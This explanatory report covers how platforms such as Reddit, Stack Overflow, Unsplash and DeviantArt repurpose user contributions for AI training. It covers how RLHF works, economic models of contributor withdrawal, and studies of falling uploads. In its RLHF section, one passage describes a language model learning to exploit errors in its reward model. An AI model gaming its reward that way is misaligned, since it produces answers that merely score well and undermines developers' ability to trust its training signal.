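# Changes in how platforms use contributed data, and their effect on the supply of human feedback for AI

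## How contributions become training data, and what human feedback is for

Many of the largest websites consist of material that their users supply, such as answers to programming questions, photographs, forum threads, and the votes that rank them. People mostly contributed this material for other people to read or view. AI companies now train models on it, and the platforms that hold it sell them access or train their own models. A data licensing deal is a contract in which a platform sells an AI company access to its users' contributions. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals, covering news, images and academic work as well as users' posts. Only six included any mention of sharing revenue with the people who made the material.

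A contributor is anyone who supplies posts, images, votes, conversations or labels, paid or unpaid. A platform makes a retroactive change of use when it puts data it already holds to a new use, whether it rewrites its terms or relies on old, broad ones. Contributors may respond by supplying less or worse material, or by leaving. A drop in contributions after such a change may have other causes. People also leave because an AI tool now does what they came for, which is called substitution, and some platforms were losing contributors before AI tools arrived. The cause matters for AI development because contributors also supply judgments, such as which of two answers is better or which one is wrong, that developers use to train and check models.

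### The licence behind a post

Someone who posts on a platform normally keeps the copyright and gives the platform a licence to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. The user agreement that Reddit, a network of discussion forums, put into force in September 2024 is typical. Users keep any ownership rights they have and grant Reddit a worldwide licence that is royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable and sublicensable.

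Users keep ownership of their posts and, because the licence is non-exclusive, can publish the same text elsewhere. The licence is also royalty-free, so Reddit owes them no payment for the text. Because the grant is perpetual and irrevocable, users cannot end it. Reddit can transfer the rights to a successor or let an outside company use a post under a sublicence. Users also waive any claim to attribution and have no veto over what Reddit does with their posts.

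Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, decided early on to put all questions, answers and comments under a Creative Commons licence, as it explained when it released them as a bulk download (Stack Overflow, 2009). Anyone may copy and adapt the material if they credit the author and distribute adaptations on the same terms.

### New terms, old terms, new buyers

The most visible changes are to the written terms. Staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, describe a genetic testing company that rewrote its privacy policy so it could share personal data with more types of third parties. The agency alleged that the company applied the new policy to people who had already handed over their data, without notifying them or getting their consent. The staff warn that quiet amendments like this may be unlawful, including those that let a company use data for AI training.

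A platform can also start a new use under old terms, which is harder to spot. Reddit's user agreement from February 2024 contains the same broad licence, with no mention of AI. The September version adds a sentence saying that the licence includes the right to use content "to train AI and machine learning models". In a filing with the state of California, Reddit described that sentence as an example of the licence's scope. If that reading is right, Reddit already had the right to train on everything posted under the earlier wording, and the new sentence gave it no further rights. Users who had posted with human readers in mind would still have reason to feel that the bargain had changed.

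Data can also pass to a new owner or buyer that the contributor never dealt with, even if the platform's terms and practices stay the same. These kinds of change often happen together. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access, according to a figure cited by Jia and colleagues, so Reddit users' contributions got a new use under old terms and a new buyer at the same time. The distinction still matters for how people react, because new written terms usually come with a notice and a date, while contributors may learn of a sale from the news or not at all.

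### Stock, flow and the limits of deletion

A platform has a stock of data that people have already contributed and a flow of new contributions. Changing the use of data retroactively is mainly a way to get more value from the stock. Contributors can do little about that, because their later decisions affect only the flow.

Deleting old posts rarely changes this, because copies exist elsewhere. Stack Overflow warns that public content "cannot often be removed from public view", in a policy passage that Dr_Jeff excerpted in *You cannot delete your contributions, but it makes sense for this service*, written for a website that annotates terms of service. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper on training AI assistants, drew its forum data from a Stack Exchange archive and a Reddit archive called Pushshift, both hosted outside the platforms. Deleting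 an answer on the site afterwards would not have changed those files. When some Stack Overflow contributors deleted or defaced their answers in 2024 to protest a deal with OpenAI, copies made in earlier years were already in circulation.

Contributors have even less control over a trained model. In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, until the model predicts the training text as well as it can. The parameters depend on the whole body of text, and no separate part of the model holds a given post. Deleting the post later does not change the trained model. To remove the post's influence reliably, the developer would have to train again without it. Methods for approximate removal exist, but contributors cannot apply them.

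### From judgments to a trained model

Most public posts enter AI systems through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Good Question!* that the Stack Exchange network, whose biggest site is Stack Overflow, supplies about 3.4 times as much text by weight as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used pretraining collection.

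A model that predicts text well may still be unhelpful or unsafe. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human feedback (people's judgments of AI outputs). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers rely on judgments because qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity have no single correct answer to copy, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those comparisons into a training signal.

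*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the standard reference. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people paid to write, compare or grade outputs for AI training. After an initial round of training on answers the annotators wrote themselves, the work went in three steps.

1. *Collect comparisons.* For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine outputs from the model. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The data set covered about 33,000 prompts.

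2. *Fit a reward model.* This is a second model, trained on the recorded judgments to predict how people would score a new output. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r.

3. *Train the language model against the reward model.* The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, for which no human supplied any label. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

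The fitting in the second step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, meaning that A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. In training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to it. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the fitting procedure moves the scores closer together and may reverse their order. Repeating this over many thousands of pairs makes the scores match the annotators' choices as closely as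 the model allows.

In the third step, the reward model is only an estimate, so a language model trained to raise its score can learn to produce answers that exploit the estimate's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's behaviour moves away from where it started. Liu and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger τ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

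A small amount of human judgment had a large effect in this experiment. Annotators preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by this method, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The judgments of a few dozen people shaped the result, and any two of the training annotators agreed only about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, cautions against treating preference data as ground truth, since people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Such errors pass into the reward model, and then into the model that developers train against it.

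Developers have since found ways to use fewer human comparisons. Some methods replace the human judge with an AI model, or with an automatic check where one exists, as for a mathematical answer. Direct preference optimisation still needs the comparisons, but it trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

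### Where the judgments come from

Human material reaches developers by three routes: public posts, the chats and votes of people using AI products, and the work of paid annotators.

Public posts are mostly used for pretraining, where a forum answer is text for the model to predict. Posts are not in themselves RLHF data, because nobody wrote them to judge an AI output. Votes on posts are much closer to that kind of feedback. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University took pairs of answers to the same forum question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. An asker's choice of an accepted answer can also be used as a preference. The team built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone and trained reward models on them. Source quality affected the results. With 800,000 pairs from each site, the model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored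 84.4 on a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

As Wang and colleagues added data and used larger models, the reward models became steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones improved at recognising correct answers. They showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference. When the team trained the models further on ordinary human comparisons, the earlier training on votes helped most where those comparisons were few. These results suggest that public votes can make a limited supply of direct human feedback go further, but not replace it.

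People who use AI products supply prompts, conversations and ratings, sometimes without thinking of these as contributions. Many of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it could train on their data. Companies also ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, or to pick the better of two answers. Lambert notes that some companies train on these votes and others use them only to evaluate models.

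Paid annotators do the more deliberate work. According to Lambert, professional workforces now generate the data sets for the most popular language models. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small and typically runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers also want comparisons of outputs from the model they are currently training, or a close relative, because models differ in the mistakes they make. An old forum answer can remain useful pretraining text for many years, but a comparison between two outputs of a retired model loses much of its value, so existing feedback is a poor substitute for new feedback.

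### Why a change of use might reduce the flow

The economic argument is a version of the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment it cannot take back and the other can then change the terms in its own favour. People who expect this invest less in the first place. A careful forum answer is such an investment, because the contributor spends the time and grants an irrevocable licence before the platform decides on the next use. FTC staff describe a similar pattern in which firms attract users with privacy commitments and then back out, leaving people who cannot easily switch services with little recourse.

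In its simplest form, a person contributes when

benefit − cost > q × L

where q is the chance, as that person sees it, of an unwelcome later use, and L is the loss that the use would bring. The loss may be money, as for a photographer whose pictures train an image generator, or privacy, or the feeling of having been used. Take a benefit of 10, a cost of 6 and a loss of 20. The contributor is 4 ahead before counting the risk, and the risk costs 20q. At q = 0.1 the expected loss is 2 and the person goes on posting. Once q passes 0.2 the person stops.

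Small signals can also change the perceived benefit of contributing. In 2022, Wachs and colleagues ran an experiment on Stack Overflow with 22,856 users, some of whom received one or two anonymous upvotes on a new question. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who received upvotes had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who did not, a relative increase of 12.9%. They were also 6.3% more likely to ask another question. The experiment did not measure trust in the platform, but it shows that some contributors are close enough to the threshold that one vote can lead them to contribute.

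This makes the effects of distrust and substitution hard to separate. Suppose an AI tool now answers most of a contributor's own questions, and the benefit of taking part in the forum falls from 10 to 8. The stopping point then drops from q = 0.2 to q = 0.1. A contributor who puts the risk at 0.15 now leaves, but would have stayed if the benefit had not fallen or if the platform had seemed fully trustworthy. Because the departure required both the lower benefit and the distrust, no method could attribute it wholly to either.

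Jia and colleagues predict that the supply of high-quality, diverse data will shrink if the people who make it get no share of its value, but their evidence covers who gets paid and doesn't measure how contributors respond. The prediction holds only if contributors notice the change, mind it, and have somewhere else to go, and the cases differ on all three. A contributor who never hears of a sale has no reason to revise q. One who wrote answers to help strangers may be glad that a model passes them on, which puts L near zero. Contributors who do notice and mind may still stay if no other site has the readers. The benefit of staying might then be 30 instead of 10, which would put the stopping point at (30 − 6)/20, or 1.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, even a contributor certain of the unwelcome use would keep posting.

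## Unsplash and DeviantArt: how photographers and artists responded

To find out whether a new use of data drives contributors away, researchers need to compare contributors whose work was used with similar contributors whose work was not. Unsplash, one of the largest free stock-photography sites, created both groups in August 2020, when it released a dataset of 25,000 photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. It did not pay the photographers or let them opt out. Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne and four co-authors compared photographers' uploads before and after the release, and found that uploads fell sharply among those whose pictures were in the dataset.

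Researchers have also found drops on two art platforms, DeviantArt and Lofter. Both added their own AI image generators, so artists there had to worry about new competition as well as the use of their work.

### A new use under an old licence

Unsplash did not need new terms for the August 2020 release because its licence already let anyone download photographs and use them commercially for free. The photographers lost no legal right, and an AI company could have collected the same pictures itself. But those who heard about the release learned that the platform was now preparing their work for AI developers. That would raise their estimate of the chance of an unwelcome use, which is the estimate that matters in the hold-up problem.

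These photographers had also agreed long before to let businesses use their pictures for free. They had less reason than most contributors to object to commercial reuse itself, so a drop in their uploads would suggest that they objected to something about AI training in particular, or to how the platform handled it.

### Fewer uploads from the affected photographers

Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 who had qualifying pictures but none selected. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose the affected photographers went from 3 uploads a month to 1.5, while the others went from 2 to 1.6. Uploads fell by 1.5 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the estimated effect of the release would be a drop of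 1.1 uploads a month.

A regression does the same calculation for thousands of people and many months at once. In its standard form it is

uploads(i, t) = β × Affected(i) × After(t) + a(i) + m(t) + error

In this equation, i is a photographer and t is a month. Affected is 1 for photographers with a picture in the dataset and 0 for the rest, and After is 1 from the release onward. The constant a(i) for each photographer accounts for lasting differences, such as one person always posting more than another. The constant m(t) for each month accounts for anything that shifted everyone's uploads together. The coefficient β is the extra change among affected photographers after the release.

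The estimate of β was about −1.1 uploads per person a month, a 38% fall relative to the mean of 2.9. Across 8,298 people, that is roughly 9,100 fewer photographs a month. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and photographers with several pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer.

*How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the co-authors works, adds that affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+. The terms of this paid service rule out using its pictures for AI training. Some may have joined for the money, but the pattern suggests that a number of photographers were willing to keep supplying Unsplash on different terms.

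Many of the photographers also post on Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change in their activity. So they had not simply moved their new pictures there. The result also counts against the idea that the affected group happened to include people who were losing interest in photography, since their Instagram posts should then have fallen too.

### Less varied pictures

According to Esade's summary of the study, the release also made new images about 4% less varied over three years, and repetition rose by 2.5%. These estimates differ from those in the study's April 2024 version, but the estimate for uploads has stayed at around 40%. The study was still a working paper when Esade wrote the summary.

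Most of the loss of variety came from a change in who was uploading. Suppose a site receives 10 pictures a month from professionals and 10 from amateurs, and 6 of the professionals' pictures and 3 of the amateurs' show something new to the site. The share of new subjects is 9 in 20, or 45%. If the professionals then halve their uploads and nobody changes what they photograph, the share falls to 6 in 15, or 40%. A platform that counted only total uploads would see them fall by a quarter and miss that pictures of new subjects had fallen by a third.

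The same thing could happen to human feedback. If the most skilled people withdraw first, a developer can lose much of the expert judgment in a data set while the number of judgments falls only a little. The Unsplash result shows this pattern for photographs, but it may not hold for people who rate or correct AI outputs, since they do different work for different reasons.

### Other explanations for the drop

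Unsplash selected pictures almost at random, but its selection of photographers was not random because those with more qualifying pictures were more likely to have at least one in the dataset. If each picture had a 5% chance of selection, a photographer with one picture would have a 5% chance of being affected, and a photographer with 20 would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20). Photographers in the affected group were therefore more prolific, on average, than those in the comparison group.

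The regression accounts for some people always posting more than others, but it does not fully account for people who had been posting unusually fast for a while. A photographer in a burst of activity would build up many pictures, become more likely to enter the dataset, and then slow to a normal pace whether or not Unsplash had released anything. This return to normal could explain part of the measured fall.

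A burst of uploads before the release, followed by a return to normal, is unlikely to explain most of the result. Such a burst would have raised the affected group's uploads relative to the other group's, but the two groups moved in parallel until August 2020. The gap also widened after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. A return to normal should be over within months, and it is hard to see why it would speed up two years later.

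Some of the extra fall after 2022 may be a response to competition from image generators. They threatened professionals' income more than amateurs' hobbies, and prolific photographers were over-represented in the affected group. The monthly constants would not account for this competition because it did not affect everyone equally. The fall between August 2020 and August 2022 does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the release itself mattered.

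The researchers did not ask photographers why they uploaded less, or whether they knew their pictures were in the dataset. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset responded more strongly, which is consistent with a reaction to its release, since they had more to object to and perhaps more chance of finding out. But they also tended to upload more and so had more uploads to cut, which weakens this evidence.

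The evidence that photographers left the site is weaker than the evidence that they uploaded less. In the April 2024 version of the study, a table shows a slightly lower survival rate for affected accounts than for others, but the text reverses the two rates. Esade reports that affected photographers were significantly more likely to leave, which agrees with the table. Affected pictures stayed on the site more often than unaffected ones, so there is no sign that photographers tried to remove the released pictures.

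### If Unsplash had released everything

Peukert and colleagues also estimated how much uploads would have fallen if Unsplash had released its whole catalogue in the same way. They put the fall at half in one place and 39% in another. The lower figure is close to what their main result implies. If every photographer reacted as the affected ones did on average, each would upload 1.1 fewer pictures from a mean of 2.9, a fall of 38%. A fall of half would require an average cut of about 1.45 pictures, a third larger than the one they measured.

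A cut of that size is possible. A full release would include every picture a photographer had uploaded, and people with more pictures in the dataset reacted more. But it would also include many occasional contributors, who have reacted less so far. The measured effect may also be too small, because photographers outside the dataset could have heard about it and cut back in case their pictures were included next. About 40% is the more defensible figure, with a wide margin on both sides.

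### DeviantArt adds an image generator

DeviantArt is one of the oldest and largest sites where artists show and sell their work. On 11 November 2022 it launched an image generator called DreamUp and included every artwork on the site in the generator's training data unless the artist opted out. Many artists complained publicly, and some closed their accounts or stopped posting. Two days later DeviantArt announced that it had reversed the default, so artworks would be excluded unless the artist opted in. In January 2023 artists filed a class action for copyright infringement against DeviantArt and two AI companies, Stability AI and Midjourney.

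Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, measured how the number of artworks changed for two groups of artists on DeviantArt. The study compared 4,388 digital artists, who draw and paint with software, with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of handmade jewellery, dolls or woodwork. All had been featured on DeviantArt's front pages before 2021 and showed no sign of using AI. The digital artists were more exposed to generative AI because an image generator can imitate a digital painting far more easily than it can replace a handmade object.

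After the launch, digital artists posted 21% fewer artworks a month than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the craft artists'. This estimate comes from a Poisson regression, which suits counts with many zeros, and about 70% of the monthly counts were zero. The coefficient is −0.24 (e^−0.24 − 1 ≈ −21%), with a standard error of 0.09, so the data are compatible with a fall of between about 6% and 34%.

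The size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. An ordinary linear regression on the same data gives a statistically insignificant fall of 12%. When Lin capped the most extreme monthly counts, the two methods gave falls of 14% and 10%. When Lin dropped the 1% of artists with the most erratic output, the methods gave 19% and 17%. All six estimates are negative, and a fall of between 10% and 20% is a fair reading. Craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, so part of the gap comes from their increase.

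These figures may leave out some of the strongest reactions, because Lin collected the data about ten months after the launch and could not see accounts that artists had already deleted. Among the remaining artists, digital artists were no more likely than craft artists to stop posting altogether. DeviantArt also had few rivals of its size, and artists who wanted clients or job offers had reasons to stay visible there.

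### The quality of what artists kept posting

Artists seem to have kept posting their better work on DeviantArt after the launch, rather than withholding it. Lin studied digital artists who also had professional Instagram accounts and matched their artworks across the two sites. Artworks that an artist posted on both sites drew more likes and comments on Instagram than those posted only on Instagram, which suggests that artists chose their better work for DeviantArt. This gap did not change significantly after the launch.

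The quality of the artist's work also made little difference. Lin divided the digital artists into three equal groups by how many downloads their earlier work had attracted. The top group cut its output by 21%, the middle group by 27% and the bottom group by 16%, but these differences are not statistically significant. When Lin instead ranked artists by how many viewers had marked their work as a favourite, the three groups cut their output by almost identical amounts.

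On Unsplash, by contrast, professionals reacted most. The difference may be partly due to sampling. Lin studied only artists whose work DeviantArt had judged good enough to feature, while the Unsplash comparison runs from professionals to casual amateurs. A difference between serious and casual contributors would be hard to see in a sample of mostly serious ones.

A platform can report growth in the number of images posted while its supply of human-made work shrinks. About 11% of the artists Lin studied had posted at least one artwork labelled as made with AI. Those who had been on the site before the launch increased their output by 55% to 60%, according to Lin's preferred method. In the linear regressions, the 539 AI users posted about 1.9 more artworks each per month, or 1,040 in all, while the 4,388 digital artists who did not use AI posted about 0.17 fewer each, or 750 in all. These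 estimates are imprecise.

### Why DeviantArt is a weaker test of consent

On Unsplash, both groups of photographers faced the same AI tools but differed in whether the platform had handed over their pictures. DeviantArt put everyone's work into the training data by default, including that of craft artists, and its two groups differed in how easily AI could imitate them. If jewellers and painters resented the default equally and cut back by the same percentage, the comparison would not show that shared reaction. It would show only the additional response of the people more exposed to AI, which competition from AI could produce even if the site had asked for everyone's consent.

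Lin attributes the fall to copyright concerns, citing its timing among other evidence. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were all public by September 2022, but most DeviantArt artists did not object until November, when they realised that their own work was in the training data. If the availability of image generators alone had caused the fall, it should have started in the summer.

Instagram posts provide another check. Among the 1,467 artists with professional Instagram accounts, digital artists cut their DeviantArt posts by 24% relative to craft artists, while their Instagram posts fell by 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Artists who were discouraged because AI could do their job would probably have posted less everywhere, so the drop seems to have been a reaction to DeviantArt specifically. That fits anger at the platform, but it also fits a dislike of sharing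 a gallery with large amounts of AI art, which DeviantArt had just made much easier to produce.

Lin tested for that crowding by checking whether digital artists received fewer views and downloads per artwork, as they should have if AI images were drawing viewers away. The preferred regressions show no significant fall in either, but the test is not very sensitive. The estimate for views is compatible with anything from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 37%, and a fall that large would give artists good reason to post less. A linear regression does show significantly fewer favourites and comments per artwork, which Lin attributes to a few extremely popular pieces.

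An artist whose audience is steady might still expect a generator trained on their recognisable style to take away commissions later, and might stop posting to avoid helping to train it. Lin allows for this motive as well as for frustration at having ideas taken. The worry about commissions is partly about consent and partly about competition, because the artist would mind the use much less if the resulting tool were no threat.

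DeviantArt reversed its opt-out rule after two days, but the reduced posting continued, on average, through the 13 months of data that followed. Artists may have stopped believing the platform's promises, in which case the brief change did lasting damage, or they may have been reacting mainly to the generator, which stayed. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a platform that changed the default without launching a generator, or one that launched a generator trained entirely on work from elsewhere.

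Lofter, a Chinese platform for art and fan fiction, comes closer to separating them, because it later removed its generator. Artists protested there too when it introduced the tool in March 2023. Lin reports that Huang, Fu and Ghose found in a 2023 study that artists then published 40% to 50% fewer artworks, with larger cuts among artists who were more prolific or also posted on other platforms. The fall persisted after Lofter removed the generator.

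Posting did not recover once Lofter's own tool was gone, as it should have if competition from the tool had been the main cause of the decline. This is some evidence that artists had stopped trusting the platform. It is not conclusive, because other image generators were still available and improving throughout 2023, and artists who had built an audience elsewhere in the meantime had less reason to return. People with accounts on other sites cut their posting more, which fits the expectation that contributors withdraw more readily when they have somewhere else to go.

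### Gans's case that AI training can improve contributions

These studies suggest that training AI on people's contributions reduces what they contribute later. However, in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans uses a theoretical model and finds that AI probably will not destroy the supply of data it learns from.

The model follows the question-and-answer format of Stack Overflow. A user posts a question, and the site shows it to one contributor chosen at random. That person can answer it or leave it for somebody else, who will see it one round later. A contributor who answers receives

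αV + u − (C + c_i)

αV is the value the contributor places on the public having an answer, and u is the personal reward for giving it, such as satisfaction or reputation. C is the part of the cost that is the same for everyone, and c_i is the contributor's own additional cost. A contributor who does nothing still gets αV, but later, when someone else answers, and so is tempted to wait.

Each contributor therefore answers only if their own cost is below some threshold ĉ, at which answering and waiting are worth the same:

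αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV × δF / (1 − (1 − F)δ)

F is the chance that the next contributor's cost is below the threshold, so that they will answer. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. The right-hand side is the value of waiting, which grows with the chance that someone else will answer.

If an AI tool trained on earlier answers can instantly handle, for free, every question that takes less than a certain amount of effort, users will try it first and post only the questions it can't handle. Fewer contributors can answer these harder questions, so a contributor who waits is less likely to see someone else answer. Each contributor then has more reason to take on a question they would previously have left alone, and their effort threshold rises.

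A numerical example shows how much depends on u. In this example, αV = 10, C = 4 and δ = 0.9, individual costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the AI handles everything with an individual cost below 1.

| Situation | Personal reward u | Threshold ĉ | Range of costs that people handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 1.8 | 0 to 1.8 |
| AI, same reward | 2 | 2.4 | 1 to 2.4 |
| AI, reward gone | 0 | 1.8 | 1 to 1.8 |
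| AI, contributors dislike supplying it | −2 | 1.4 | 1 to 1.4 |

With the reward unchanged, people and AI together handle costs up to 2.4, compared with 1.8 before, which is Gans's main result. But the range that people handle themselves narrows from 1.8 to 1.4. It narrows for any values in which people go on answering, because a contributor will accept a higher cost only if the chance of help from others has fallen. Gans counts the AI's answers as part of the enlarged supply, which is reasonable for a user who wants an answer, but a developer looking for fresh human judgment would care more about the narrower range that people cover.

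If contributors lose their personal reward, the threshold falls back to 1.8 and the gain disappears. If they dislike helping to train a commercial product, the threshold falls to 1.4 and users are worse off than without the AI.

Gans's model differs from the Unsplash finding because it keeps u fixed. Gans acknowledges that u could fall, for instance through "user repugnance" at giving contributions to commercial AI companies, and that this might reverse the conclusion. The Unsplash release is close to a direct test of that possibility. Photographers became less willing to upload even though, in August 2020, no AI tool was taking over the easier requests for stock photographs, which is the mechanism that raises the threshold in Gans's model.

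The two results are therefore compatible. Gans describes substitution that occurs while contributors' goodwill is intact. During the first two years on Unsplash, goodwill fell but there was very little substitution. DeviantArt had both substitution and a loss of goodwill. Which effect is larger on a given platform depends on how many contributors know about the new use and mind it, and on how much of the easy work AI has taken over.

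The model also takes the AI's ability as given, which matters over longer periods. If the AI can answer everything that contributors would have been willing to answer, they stop contributing, and Gans counts this as a gain because users still get their answers. That reasoning holds for questions whose answers don't change. For a new programming language or a newly discovered software fault, the AI would have no earlier answers to learn from, and the people who might have supplied them would be out of the habit of contributing.

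Paying contributors could replace lost goodwill, since a payment enters the equation in the same place as u. In the example, a payment of 2 per answer brings the threshold back to 2.4 when the personal reward has gone. This is expensive because the developer also pays people who would have answered for nothing. Of every 100 contributors who see a question too hard for the AI, about 8 would answer unpaid and 14 would answer if paid, so the developer spends 28 to gain 6 answers, or about 4.7 each. Gans also points out that when payment makes everyone more likely to answer, each contributor can more safely wait for somebody else, which weakens the effect of the payment. An AI company acting in its own interest would therefore decline to pay for some answers that are worth more than they cost to produce.

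## Stack Overflow: the OpenAI deal, the protest edits and the fall in questions

Contributors to Stack Overflow, the site whose format Gans used for his model, had two new reasons to stop posting within eighteen months. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could answer many programming questions instantly. In May 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to supply its contributors' answers to OpenAI, and some contributors deleted or overwrote their work in protest. Weekly posts had already halved by the time of the deal, and the pattern of the decline suggests that the main cause was people using ChatGPT instead of posting.

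### Which licence applied to which post

Stack Overflow's posts have always carried a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse. In September 2019 the company announced that version 4.0 of the licence would cover everything on its sites, including posts that people had written under versions 2.5 and 3.0.

Contributors objected that only an author can put existing text under new terms. Version 3.0 of the licence lets someone who adapts a work publish the adaptation under a later version, but an unaltered copy has to keep the original licence. In 2020 the company instead began labelling each post with a licence version based on its date: 2.5 before 8 April 2011, 3.0 from then until 2 May 2018, and 4.0 afterwards. Stack Exchange Community's *stackexchange_20240630_revised* (2024), a bulk copy of the network's posts, lists the licence in every entry.

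All three versions require credit, so the dispute made little difference to what AI companies could do with the posts. But contributors learned from it that the company was willing to change the terms on posts they had already contributed.

Contributors also license their posts directly to the company. In a debate recorded in *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI*, a volunteer moderator called rene argued that this second licence doesn't require attribution, so the company could sell access without breaking any promise. Another contributor, Travis J, replied that AI models often reproduce code word for word, and that doing so without credit violates the Creative Commons licence.

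### The 2023 strike and the missing data dump

Five days after ChatGPT's release, moderators banned answers written by it. According to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026), they did so because the answers read well but were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators across the Stack Exchange network to stop suspending people for suspected AI-written posts. It believed that moderators relied too much on unreliable AI detectors and were driving newcomers away. Moderators said that they mainly used their own judgement, and that the policy the company published the next day differed from the private one.

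Moderators went on strike on 5 June 2023. By 9 June the strike letter had more than 1,100 signatures, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). DevClass reported that the signatories included 113 of the network's 538 elected moderators, about a fifth. One striker told IT Brew that spam now often stayed up for half an hour or more.

That same week, contributors noticed that the regular public copy of the network's data had not appeared. Stack Exchange had published these data dumps on the Internet Archive for years. They gave contributors some protection against the company, because anyone unhappy with its conduct could host the whole archive elsewhere. The company had switched off the upload on 28 March without telling contributors, and its chief technology officer said it was looking for ways to control access. Strikers added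 the return of the dumps to their demands, and the company resumed them on 14 June, according to the *Stack Exchange* page by Archive Team, a group of volunteers who preserve websites.

Representatives of the strikers and the company reached an agreement on 2 August. The company published the private policy and agreed to work with moderators to test which signs of AI writing were reliable enough to justify removing a post.

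*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the strike based on 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and 14 interviews. Interviewees traced their distrust to earlier events, above all the company's sudden dismissal of a well-known volunteer moderator in 2019. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. Another said many people accepted the company making money from commercial use of the data, but considered it a serious violation to close the data to researchers and other users.

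Some interviewees contributed less to Stack Exchange during and after the strike and put more into their own websites or Codidact, a non-profit alternative that contributors had started building after the 2019 dismissal. Few communities moved as a whole. One contributor valued Stack Exchange because no other site had so many people giving carefully curated answers. The hold-up model predicts that unhappy contributors stay in that situation. Wu and colleagues contacted 195 people and recruited partly through a chat server that strikers had set up, so their interviews explain why some people cut back but not how many did.

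### What Google and OpenAI bought

Stack Overflow announced a deal with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI on 6 May. OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* counted more than 59 million questions and answers in the archive. OpenAI would get access through a paid data service, OverflowAPI, and Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own AI products. According to Stack Overflow's press release, OpenAI would use content and "feedback from the Stack Overflow community" to improve its models and would credit the community inside ChatGPT. The release did not define feedback, though the site's votes and corrections are obvious candidates.

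AI developers already had most of the archive, because earlier models had trained on the public dumps. The deal gave OpenAI a steady supply of new posts and Stack Overflow a paying customer for them. Contributors also learned from the public announcement where their work was going.

The company had more reason to restrict the free copies once it had found buyers for the data. On 12 July 2024 it announced that it would stop uploading the dumps to the Internet Archive. People would have to log in to download them and agree that the files were for projects that "do not include training a large language model". The Creative Commons licence still lets anyone who has a copy pass it on, so the company said it would refuse future downloads to people who shared a file for AI training. heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* quotes a prominent member who said that the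 company was still selling the data to AI companies and only wanted to stop them getting it for free.

Volunteers have kept re-uploading the dumps. *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* warns that some earlier releases contained garbage data that users have to filter out, so anyone relying on the public archive has to check it more carefully than before.

### The protest of May 2024

Stack Overflow (2024) announced the OpenAI deal in a short post on the network's policy forum, with a link to the press release. The first people to reply asked whether authors would get credit or a share of the money. Within hours, people wrote that they would contribute elsewhere from then on, and the next day one person announced a plan to delete or deface their own answers one by one.

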